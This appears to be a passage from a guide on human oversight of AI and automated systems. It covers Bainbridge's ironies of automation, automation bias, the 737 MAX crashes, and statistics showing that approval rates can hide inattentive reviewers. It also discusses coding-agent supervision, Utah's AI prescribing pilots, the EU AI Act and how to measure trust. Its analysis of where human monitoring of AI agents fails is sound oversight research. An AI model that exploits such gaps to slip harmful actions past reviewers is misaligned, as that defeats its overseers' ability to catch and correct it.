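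How much work to hand over to a system depends on how predictable it is. If testers have found the system reliable on a given kind of case, it can recommend or take an action. Where they have found it unreliable, or have not tested it, the system should offer options or a draft and leave the choice to the person.

| Decision | Time | Can anyone undo it? | Stakes | Predictable? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
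| Agent compares trains | Hours | Nothing to undo | Low | Yes | Acts alone and shows the results |
| Agent reserves a seat with free cancellation | Hours | Yes | Low | Yes | Acts, then reports at once |
| Agent buys a non-refundable ticket | Hours | No | Moderate | Yes | Asks first, showing the price and terms |
| Agent writes to a client to move a meeting | Hours | No | Moderate | No | Drafts the message, and the user sends it |
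| Patient receives another dose | Minutes | Not easily | High | Only partly, since sensors cannot assess pain | Patient asks, and the pump enforces the limits |
| Car brakes for a pedestrian | A second or two | No | High | Yes, on streets where it has a long record | Acts alone, and engineers review the records |
| Car meets a closed lane on a freeway | Seconds | Not always | High | No | Stays off freeways until it passes tests there |

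The last row describes the hardest kind of decision, in which a person has too little time to act and there is too little evidence to trust the machine. Designers have to change the task, because moving control from one to the other does not help. They can do this either by making the car slow down early enough for someone to advise it or by keeping it away from the situation. California has taken the second approach and will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely.

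## Checking that human oversight works in use

An AI agent that asks before it buys a non-refundable ticket gives the traveller formal control over the purchase, but the traveller may be unable to use that control. By the fortieth request of the day, they may approve without reading, or the screen may show the price but not the date. A design document can establish that somebody has the right to stop a system, but a tester has to watch them use it to find out whether they would stop it at the right moment.

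### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that in factories and power plants, designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them every task that nobody could work out how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator brings a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching the automatic controls may perform like a novice when they fail. The work is also likely to be harder than usual then, because something has already gone wrong. Knowledge of the process also fades without use. Bainbridge suspected that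 the automated plants of her time depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack this experience.

Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

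Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms work better, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

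Her most serious objection is that the operator may have "an impossible task". A company installs a computer to make certain decisions faster than a person can and to take more into account. The operator cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to approve them.

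This objection applies to some AI systems more than others, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it. The nurse who reviews the hospital's referral letters can see at once that a letter mentions chest pain and that the AI has marked it routine. She would be in the position Bainbridge describes if the AI had predicted the patient's risk from 300 blood measurements.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) builds on Bainbridge's paper, which did not conclude that plants should do without people. The 2025 paper argues that engineers treat variability in human behaviour as a liability, although their own training programmes, procedures and automation would seldom work without it. Licklider similarly gave people the rare situations that no program had provided for. In both cases, people can contribute this flexibility only if their work keeps them informed and in practice.

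### Automation bias and situation awareness

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output more than the evidence justifies. It can make people follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The nurse might accept the AI's advice that a letter is routine even though it describes sudden weight loss. She might also miss that a letter's second page is missing, because the AI processed the first page without a warning. Relying on a system that is usually right saves effort and usually does no harm, so people who do it are not necessarily lazy.

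Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A programmer who leaves an agent to work for an hour and comes back to 30 changed files has lost much of it. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *The European commitment to human-centered technology*, arguing that people can oversee a system only to the extent that they perceive, understand and can predict how it processes information. They also point out that questionnaires about satisfaction with an explanation mostly assess the system rather than the user's awareness. A tester can measure that awareness directly by pausing the work and asking the user what the agent has just done and what it will do next.

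The two problems need different remedies. Someone with automation bias has the evidence but gives it too little weight, so recording their own judgement before they see the system's may help. That will not help the programmer, who needs an account of what changed while they were away.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the 737 MAX show that a formal power to override an automatic system can be of little use in practice. The aircraft's automatic control system, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The pilots could raise the nose with a switch on the control column, but seconds later the software pushed it down again. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed soon afterwards, killing all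 189 people on board.

Two switches in the cockpit would have cut power to the motor that MCAS was driving. The day before, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. So pilots could override the software, but Boeing had not told either crew that the software existed, and the second crew did not work out what was happening in time.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the symptoms as a familiar fault and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the company's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. The Lion Air pilots had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings while they tried to find the cause. A test in which only one thing goes wrong will therefore overestimate how well people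 cope.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing gave airlines and pilots information that the Lion Air crew had lacked. It told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots of the switches. On 10 March 2019 MCAS activated on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crew used the switches. With the motor off, they had to raise the nose by turning a wheel by hand, but they could not move it at the speed they were flying. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

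### Five conditions for effective oversight

A person can oversee a system effectively only if they have enough information, time, competence, authority and motive. Even a well-trained reviewer with full authority cannot do this without time to read. Testers should therefore check each requirement separately, under realistic working conditions.

| Condition | What the person needs | How to test it |
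|---|---|---|
| Information | The facts needed to judge this action | Ask reviewers what will happen if they approve, then compare their answers with what does happen |
| Time | Long enough to notice, understand and respond | Measure how long reviewers need to judge correctly, and compare it with what they get at the busiest hour |
| Competence | The skill to recognise an error and put it right | Have them do the task without the system, including rare cases, and repeat this every few months |
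| Authority | The power to stop the action and make the decision stick | Run an unannounced drill in which they must stop a live action, and record whether it stops and whether anyone overrules them |
| Motive | A reason to look for errors and report them | Compare what happens to someone who refuses too often with what happens to someone who misses an error |

The test of whether reviewers have enough time should include their other duties. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. She thinks failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant.

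To keep operators competent, Bainbridge suggests that they control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The hospital could have the nurse mark one batch of letters a week without the AI. This would keep her in practice and show whether she still gets about 80% right on her own. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wants training to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

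Motive is the easiest condition to overlook because it does not appear on the screen. If a company counts how many actions each reviewer clears per hour, careful reviewers will look slow. A reviewer who wrongly refuses an action hears about it the same day from the colleague who wanted it, but a wrong approval may never be discovered. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. The operators had a motive their managers had not planned for, possibly that they found running the plant more interesting than watching it.

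### What an approval rate conceals

A company with a human reviewer will usually know how many actions the reviewer approves. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and the reviewer rejects 50. The approval rate is 95%, but this is compatible with useful oversight and with none:

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Actions approved | 950 | 950 |
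| Harmful actions rejected, out of 20 | 8 (40%) | 1 (5%) |
| Harmless actions rejected, out of 980 | 42 (4.3%) | 49 (5%) |
| Harmful actions approved | 12 | 19 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 0 |

The inattentive reviewer does no better than picking 50 actions at random, because 2% of the 50 are harmful, the same share as among all the actions. The careful reviewer catches eight times as many harmful actions, but nobody could tell the two reviewers apart by their approval rates.

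Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise. It is calculated as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of harmful actions the reviewer rejects and F is the share of harmless actions they reject. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For the careful reviewer, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.043) is −1.72, so d′ is about 1.5. For the inattentive reviewer, the two shares are equal, so d′ is zero.

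The share of harmful actions caught is misleading on its own, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 20. d′ measures the ability to recognise harm separately from the readiness to reject actions. If the company told the careful reviewer to be stricter and her ability stayed the same, she would have to reject about 260 harmless actions to catch 16 of the 20 harmful ones. To catch 16 while rejecting only 42 harmless actions, she would need a d′ of about 2.6. Telling her to be more careful is unlikely to achieve that, but better information or more time might.

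Twenty harmful actions are too few for a precise result. A reviewer who catches 8 of 20 might have a true catch rate between about 19% and 64%. The second result is not conclusive either, since a reviewer with a true catch rate of 20% would catch one or none in about 7% of such tests. The calculation also gives all harms equal weight, so testers should report the worst misses separately.

The company also has to know which actions were harmful. In ordinary use it doesn't, because nobody rechecks what the reviewer approved. Testers can plant harmful actions among the real ones, as long as they block the planted ones from taking effect. They can also have a second person examine a random sample of approved actions without seeing the first decision.

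Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that testers sometimes plant errors, and showing them afterwards which errors were planted, should reduce that risk. If 2% of the actions in a test are harmful but only one in 10,000 is in real use, reviewers will probably be more alert in the test. This problem is harder to remove, so the test result is best treated as an upper limit on how well reviewers do at work.

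### How people supervise coding agents

Programmers were among the first people to supervise AI agents all day, and the companies that make the agents can record what those programmers do. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the permission requests it showed them. As with the two reviewers, we cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether the agent seldom proposed anything objectionable or users had stopped reading the requests.

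Changes in behaviour over time are more informative. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among the most experienced. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for newer users.

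Anthropic interprets this as a change in method, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and for a programmer who can undo most changes, watching may be a better use of attention than answering 40 separate requests. But Bainbridge worried about this arrangement because it depends on people noticing a rare problem in work they no longer do themselves. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The figures come from the company that sells the agent, and they measure interruptions but not whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed.

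*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang et al., 2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. The developers liked working with agents, but they kept control of the software's design and used their expertise to direct the agents and check the results. This suggests that people can delegate work and still control it when they know the work well. It is weaker evidence about beginners, who may delegate just as much without being able to recognise a bad result. An employer could test this with its own staff by planting faults in an agent's work and comparing how many the experienced staff and the beginners find.

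### Utah's staged checks on an AI that prescribes

Utah is trying a different approach, in which human review becomes lighter as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 the state let Nolla Health use AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne, under physician oversight in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the system proposes a treatment.

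ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. Two physicians independently review every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalated. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

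Reports differ on the review schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The schedule matters to patients because a mistake might go unnoticed for a day with daily reviews, but for a week or more with weekly samples.

After the first 100 patients, the physician can discover a wrong prescription and contact the patient, but can no longer prevent it. This is easier to accept for acne than for most conditions. The system offers only creams and other topical treatments, does not handle severe acne, and must choose from treatment plans approved in advance. As with the pain pump, these limits protect patients even without anyone monitoring them. Patients can also message a physician at any time.

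The conditions for moving on are less demanding than they sound. Agreement with physicians has the same weakness as an approval rate, because physicians who see the AI's proposal first may accept it by default. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That figure would be stronger evidence if the clinicians had chosen a treatment before seeing the AI's, or if testers had planted some unsuitable prescriptions and counted how many the clinicians caught. The samples are also small. If physicians agree in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, and if none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the risk could still be as high as 3%. Serious reactions to acne creams are rare anyway, so their absence is weak evidence that the AI chose the right one.

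A 10% sample will reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were wrong, the sample would miss all 10 about 35% of the time. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but patients whose treatment doesn't work may not report anything.

A similar arrangement led to a dispute over an earlier Utah pilot, in which AI renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then about 10% at random. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that nobody had consulted it and that every renewal requires a clinical decision, for example about side effects or new drug interactions. The board called for an immediate suspension, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason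 not to suspend the pilot immediately, but it did not address the board's objection to what would happen once physicians stopped reviewing every renewal. Nolla Health did work with the board before its launch.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. It also states that it is not an endorsement. However, Utah can waive only its own laws. The law professor Sara Gerke asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the system counts as a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed federal permission first.

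### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include enough time, but neither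 article mentions the overseers' motives.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles. They were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but will now apply to them from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. If the hospital's letter-reading software counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the later date applies. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private firm could therefore keep an older system for years without meeting either article.

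The Act sets no figure for "effective" oversight or "appropriate" accuracy. Calero Valdez and colleagues complained that the draft required information about accuracy without specifying the level of detail or the acceptable methods. The final version also leaves the choice of metric open, so the hospital's supplier could declare an accuracy of 88% without saying how many urgent letters the system misses.

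Technical standards should eventually supply some of the detail, and providers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The duty concerning automation bias is particularly hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can design the nurse's screen well, but the hospital decides whether she has 20 letters an hour to check or 200. Awareness is also an odd requirement, because a reviewer who can explain automation bias perfectly can still approve a bad action a minute later. An inspector would learn more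 from a test with planted errors. The Act does not require such a test, but a provider and a deployer could run one together.

### Safeguard or scapegoat

Some critics think that requirements like these do more for companies than for the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He wants institutions to show, before they adopt a system, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

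The careful reviewer in the earlier example is evidence against dismissing oversight altogether. She stopped eight harmful actions, but she also spent her time on the reviews and needlessly refused 42 other actions. If each harmful action would have cost the company £10,000 and each needless refusal cost it £50, she saved £80,000 and wasted £2,100. If each harmful action would have cost only £200, she saved £1,600, which is less than the refusals cost, so the company would have been better off without her even before paying her salary.

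But this calculation assumes that the company would have used the agent even without a reviewer. If it would not have accepted 20 harmful actions in every 1,000, and used the agent only because a person would check every action, then without her there would have been no agent and no harm. In that case, her presence led to 12 harmful actions rather than preventing eight. This is the critics' best argument, and it is strongest when nobody has measured how many harmful actions the reviewer catches. A company that knew she would miss 12 of the 20 might have narrowed the agent's permissions or waited for a better agent.

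Blaming her for those 12 would also be unfair, because she did not choose the number of actions, the time for each or the information on the screen. The people who chose these had more power to prevent the harm, and the tracing condition for meaningful human control suggests that they are responsible, provided they understood the system. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health similarly makes the company responsible for monitoring, though it does not rule out action against a careless physician.

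Much of the disagreement disappears if the reviewer's performance has consequences for the system as well as for the reviewer. The hospital could decide in advance that the nurse must catch at least 90% of planted letters that the AI has wrongly marked routine. If she catches only half, the hospital should give her fewer letters or better information and test again. If that fails too, it should stop counting her review as a safeguard and ask whether the AI is accurate enough to use without one.

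## Measuring trust and deciding how much is warranted

A nurse who trusts the hospital's AI too much will skim letters it has marked routine, and one who trusts it too little will redo work it did correctly. The hospital therefore needs to know how much its nurses trust the system and what would justify that trust. The most widely used account of what justifies trust comes from research on colleagues in ordinary organisations.

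### What trust rests on

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters, whether or not anyone can monitor or control them. People decide whether to trust a colleague partly by judging whether the colleague has the relevant skills (ability), wishes them well (benevolence) and keeps to principles they accept (integrity). A skilled mechanic who recommends repairs that a car doesn't need has ability without benevolence. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, which matters most before they know much about the other party.

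This definition excludes some things that look like trust. A manager who always punishes people who bring bad news is predictable, but employees keep bad news to themselves as a result. An employee may also cooperate with a colleague they distrust, because they know a manager would punish the colleague for cheating.

Lee and See (2004) applied these ideas to machines in *Trust in automation*, which is the source of the definition of trust in the lift example. They treat trust as an attitude, whereas Mayer and colleagues treat it as a willingness to act. In Lee and See's account, beliefs lead to an attitude, the attitude to an intention, and the intention to behaviour. The nurse might believe that the AI reads typed letters well, feel confident in it and intend to follow its marks, but then ignore them because opening the program takes too long.

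Lee and See also replaced the three human qualities with performance, process and purpose:

| Quality in a person | Equivalent in a machine | What the user needs to know | Evidence at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | What it does, and how well | Share of correct marks on each kind of letter |
| Integrity | Process | How it works | Whether its marks depend on the patient's symptoms or on something irrelevant, such as the letterhead |
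| Benevolence | Purpose | Why people built it | Whether its designers meant it to find urgent patients or to cut the number of appointments |

Trust based on only one of these is fragile. If the nurse trusts the AI only because it has been right so far, a few bad mistakes may destroy her trust. If she also understands how it works and what its designers intended, she can make better sense of the mistakes.

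### Why "promote trust" is a poor aim

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when some paper mill operators rejected automatic controls that could have helped them.

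A person's trust can be right on average but wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See add two requirements. Trust has good resolution if large differences in a system's capability produce large differences in trust. It has high specificity if it varies with the function the system is performing or with conditions at the time.

The hospital's letters show why specificity matters. Suppose 125 of its 1,000 old letters are handwritten. The AI marks 805 of the 875 typed letters correctly (92%) but only 75 of the handwritten ones (60%), which makes 880 in total. The nurse gets 80% of each kind right. If she follows the AI on typed letters and her own judgement on handwritten ones, they mark 905 letters correctly (805 + 100). The supplier then runs a campaign to promote trust, with a friendlier screen and a talk about the system's 88% accuracy, and she starts to accept every mark the AI makes.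 Her trust has risen, but the total falls to 880, so 25 more letters are marked wrongly.

Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, which sometimes means reducing trust. To achieve appropriate trust, researchers who study human-robot teams recommend methods such as showing users examples of failures, a record of past performance and warnings when an error is likely, according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023).

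They also question the common assumption that explaining an AI system's output increases trust. Experiments have produced mixed results, possibly because an explanation can expose a fault. If the nurse learns that the AI marked a letter as routine because of the letterhead, she should trust it less. In a study where only increases in trust counted as success, this useful explanation would be a failure.

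### Warranted trust

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trust in AI always concerns a particular expectation, which they call a contract. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A program that sorts loan applicants into two groups and is right only half the time might still deserve trust for some applicants. If it is usually right about one part of the population and usually wrong about the rest, a loan officer who knows this can use it for the part it usually gets right.

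They call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the trust would change if someone made the system better or worse at keeping the contract. For example, a company with a large budget may produce an accurate model and an attractive interface. Users who trust the model because of the interface have unwarranted trust, even though the model is trustworthy. Lee and See cite studies in which trust in websites depended on features with no obvious link to quality, such as cool colours, a balanced layout and photographs of the organisation.

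It is useful to distinguish "calibrated" trust from "warranted" trust, although Jacovi and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms. The nurse could have exactly the right amount of trust for the wrong reason. Nobody would notice until a software update made the AI less accurate without changing the screen, and her trust stayed the same.

Warranted trust can come from a system's reasoning or from its record. A patient might trust one doctor for citing respectable studies and another for a long history of correct diagnoses. To trust an AI system for its reasoning, users have to understand how it actually reasons and know roughly what good reasoning about the task looks like. Many users can do neither, so they have to depend on test results or an expert's opinion. Trusting a record means trusting the evaluation behind it. If a supplier tested its software only on typed letters, the results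 don't justify trusting it with handwritten ones.

### The objection that nobody can trust a machine

Mayer and colleagues limit their definition to parties whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition". A lift that stops between floors, for example, does not choose to stop. The philosophers Romaric Jannel and Jonathan Tallant distinguish whether something deserves trust from the prior question of whether it is the kind of thing anyone can trust. Critics who think AI is not that kind of thing say people can only rely on it, as they rely on a shelf to hold their books. A shelf that collapses has not betrayed its owner, because it never had any goodwill towards them.

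The philosopher Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues respond by redefining trustworthiness for AI. They see no reason why it must mirror trustworthiness in people, and suggest basing it on reliability together with qualities such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Jacovi and colleagues speak of trust in AI only when the user attributes intentions to the system, and accept that "reliance" may be a better word otherwise.

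Another response is that people who trust an AI system are really trusting the people and institutions behind it. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers they have never met because they trust how engineers are trained and regulated. Shneiderman's proposals for audits, certification and insurance apply the same idea to AI. This response deals well with benevolence, since a supplier can have good or bad motives even if its software has none. It also means that complaints go to somebody who can answer them.

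But trusting the supplier is not enough, because the nurse may rightly believe that the company is honest and competent and still not know that its software misreads handwriting. Her attitude to the software affects how carefully she checks the marks, so the hospital has reason to measure it, whether or not it is called trust. The objection does affect how questions should be worded, since those about motives and honesty should name the supplier, while those about accuracy should name the software.

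### A scale with 12 items

Researchers often measure trust without defining it. Bach, Khan and colleagues (2022) reviewed 23 studies in *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* and found that only seven defined trust. Four of these used Mayer's definition and two used Lee and See's, so even these studies were not all measuring the same thing. Surveys were the most common method. Thirteen studies used them alone, and three combined them with interviews or focus groups.

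The most popular questionnaire in this field is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has seven items about trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five about distrust, for instance whether the system is deceptive. People answer each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95, and concluded that the 12 items measured one attitude. Many researchers have therefore reversed the distrust answers, so that 7 becomes 1, and averaged all 12.

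Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether this works for AI. They recruited people in the United States online and kept 1,485 after removing unusable responses. Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two systems behaved well and the other badly, and participants filled in the questionnaire after each video. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, and the bad one stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a pedestrian at a crossing without seeming to slow down. The average scores differed greatly:

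| Video | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot giving right answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot giving wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car driving safely | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car not seeming to slow for a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The researchers then compared two explanations of the answers. In the first, one attitude running from distrust to trust accounts for all 12 items. In the second, trust accounts for seven items and distrust for the other five. They used three standard measures of how well each model fitted the data:

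| Measure of fit | Acceptable value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (improvement over a model in which the items are unrelated) | At least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| SRMR (typical gap between predicted and actual correlations) | At most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| RMSEA (remaining error, allowing for the model's complexity) | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

The single-factor model failed all three criteria. The two-factor model met two but missed the third by a wide margin, so it is acceptable but not good. Trust and distrust were strongly but far from perfectly correlated (−0.70). Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust and never combining them.

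The second factor may partly reflect how the items are worded. People sometimes misread or skip over negative statements, which could make the five distrust items correlate with one another for reasons unrelated to distrust. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that positive feelings had a correlation of 0.41 with trust and only −0.17 with distrust. This supports the distinction between trust and distrust, although people who readily agree with any positive statement would produce some of the same pattern.

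The experiment is also an easy test of the scale. Almost anyone can spot a chatbot that gets the colour of the sky wrong, so the results don't establish that the scale would detect a fall in accuracy from 88% to 80%. The participants were watching other people's interactions and had nothing at risk themselves. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, so the participants' answers may describe how trustworthy the systems looked more than how much the participants trusted them.

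### Two people with the same score

A combined score can hide important differences. For example, the hospital might give the questionnaire to the nurse, who has used the AI for a year, and to a colleague who started on Monday. The nurse averages 6 on both the trust and the distrust items because she has seen the AI do well on typed letters and badly on handwritten ones. Her colleague has seen little of the AI and averages 3 for trust and 1.8 for distrust.

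To combine the scores, the hospital subtracts each distrust answer from 8 and averages all 12 items. This gives (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.33 for the nurse and (7 × 3 + 5 × 6.2) / 12 = 4.33 for her colleague. The colleague needs an introduction to the system, while the nurse already understands it and would benefit from software that reads handwriting better. A manager who saw only the combined scores might send both of them to the same training session.

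Scharowski and colleagues think that high trust combined with high distrust may be the best state for users of a system that is good at some tasks and bad at others. That is true only if users trust it on the tasks it does well. Someone who trusted the AI with handwriting and distrusted it with typed letters could get the same two scores as the nurse, so the hospital should ask about each kind of letter separately.

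### What other methods can show

Questionnaires are only one way to study trust, and each method leaves something out:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tested questionnaire | How strong trust and distrust are, and how groups or dates compare | Why people feel as they do |
| Single question | Quick changes, since people can answer it after every task | Whether people understand "trust" in the same way, and whether distrust is present too |
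| Interview | Reasons, and problems that the researcher had not thought of | How common each view is, unless the sample is large |
| Behaviour | Whether people follow the system in practice | Whether trust is the reason |

Behaviour is difficult to interpret as a measure of trust because other things also affect it. Lee and See report that people tend to work manually when they have more confidence in themselves than in the machine. In one study of a navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' reliance on it more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one, because drivers had a better alternative in the familiar city, even though the aid was no worse there.

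A questionnaire can also stop measuring what it was designed to measure when researchers alter it. According to an estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, more than half of publications change the wording of the items, and few then check whether the new version still measures the same thing. Even replacing "system" with "AI", as Scharowski and colleagues did, could change the answers, because people react differently to the two words. Questions that a team writes for a single study are riskier still, because they may all sound relevant but measure different things, and nobody can compare the results with those of other studies.

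Measuring trust only once is another common weakness, because trust changes with experience. Lee and See report that people who first meet an unreliable system continue to trust it less after it improves. If they stop using it, they have no chance to notice the improvement. Small faults with unpredictable effects can damage trust more than a large but consistent fault, which people can learn to work around. A hospital that asked the nurse about her trust only after the supplier's demonstration would learn little about how much she trusted the system six months later.

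### What population surveys measure

The polling company Gallup published the newest large survey, covering 37 countries, on 22 September 2026. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern, while trust varies widely between countries. In 34 of the 37, more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Feeling positive about AI in general is different from trusting it. A person may feel positive about AI because it helps scientists design medicines, and still not trust a chatbot with a tax return.

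Asking the same survey question in every country is also hard. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho explain that awareness and use of AI vary so much that a question easily understood in one country may confuse people in another. Some of the difference between two countries' answers could therefore come from how people understood the question.

Surveys that do use the word "trust" often ask about organisations. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) is based mainly on whether people trust each AI brand "to do the right thing", which is closer to benevolence and integrity than to accuracy. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers trust in governments and the European Union to regulate AI. People can have different opinions of a technology and its makers, so it matters which one a survey asks about. Euronews' *AI has failed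 to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes European and American surveys in which distrust extended to the executives promoting AI.

The public's trust also depends on a tool's purpose. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), 46% of people across 32 countries said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers. Mixed feelings are also common. Ipsos found that 52% of people under 35 were nervous about AI and 56% were excited. If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% were both, which a single scale from nervous to excited could not record.

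Such surveys mainly help the hospital predict how new staff and patients will react at first, when they know the technology only by reputation. Nobody can use them to decide whether trust is warranted, because "AI" in general has no error rate to compare that trust with.

### Testing whether trust follows quality

Before measuring anything, the hospital should write down who trusts whom to do what. "Staff trust the AI" is too vague. "The nurse trusts the software to mark typed letters as the specialists would" is specific enough to test, and so is "patients trust the supplier to keep their letters private". These need separate questions, because the nurse could reasonably say yes to one and no to the other.

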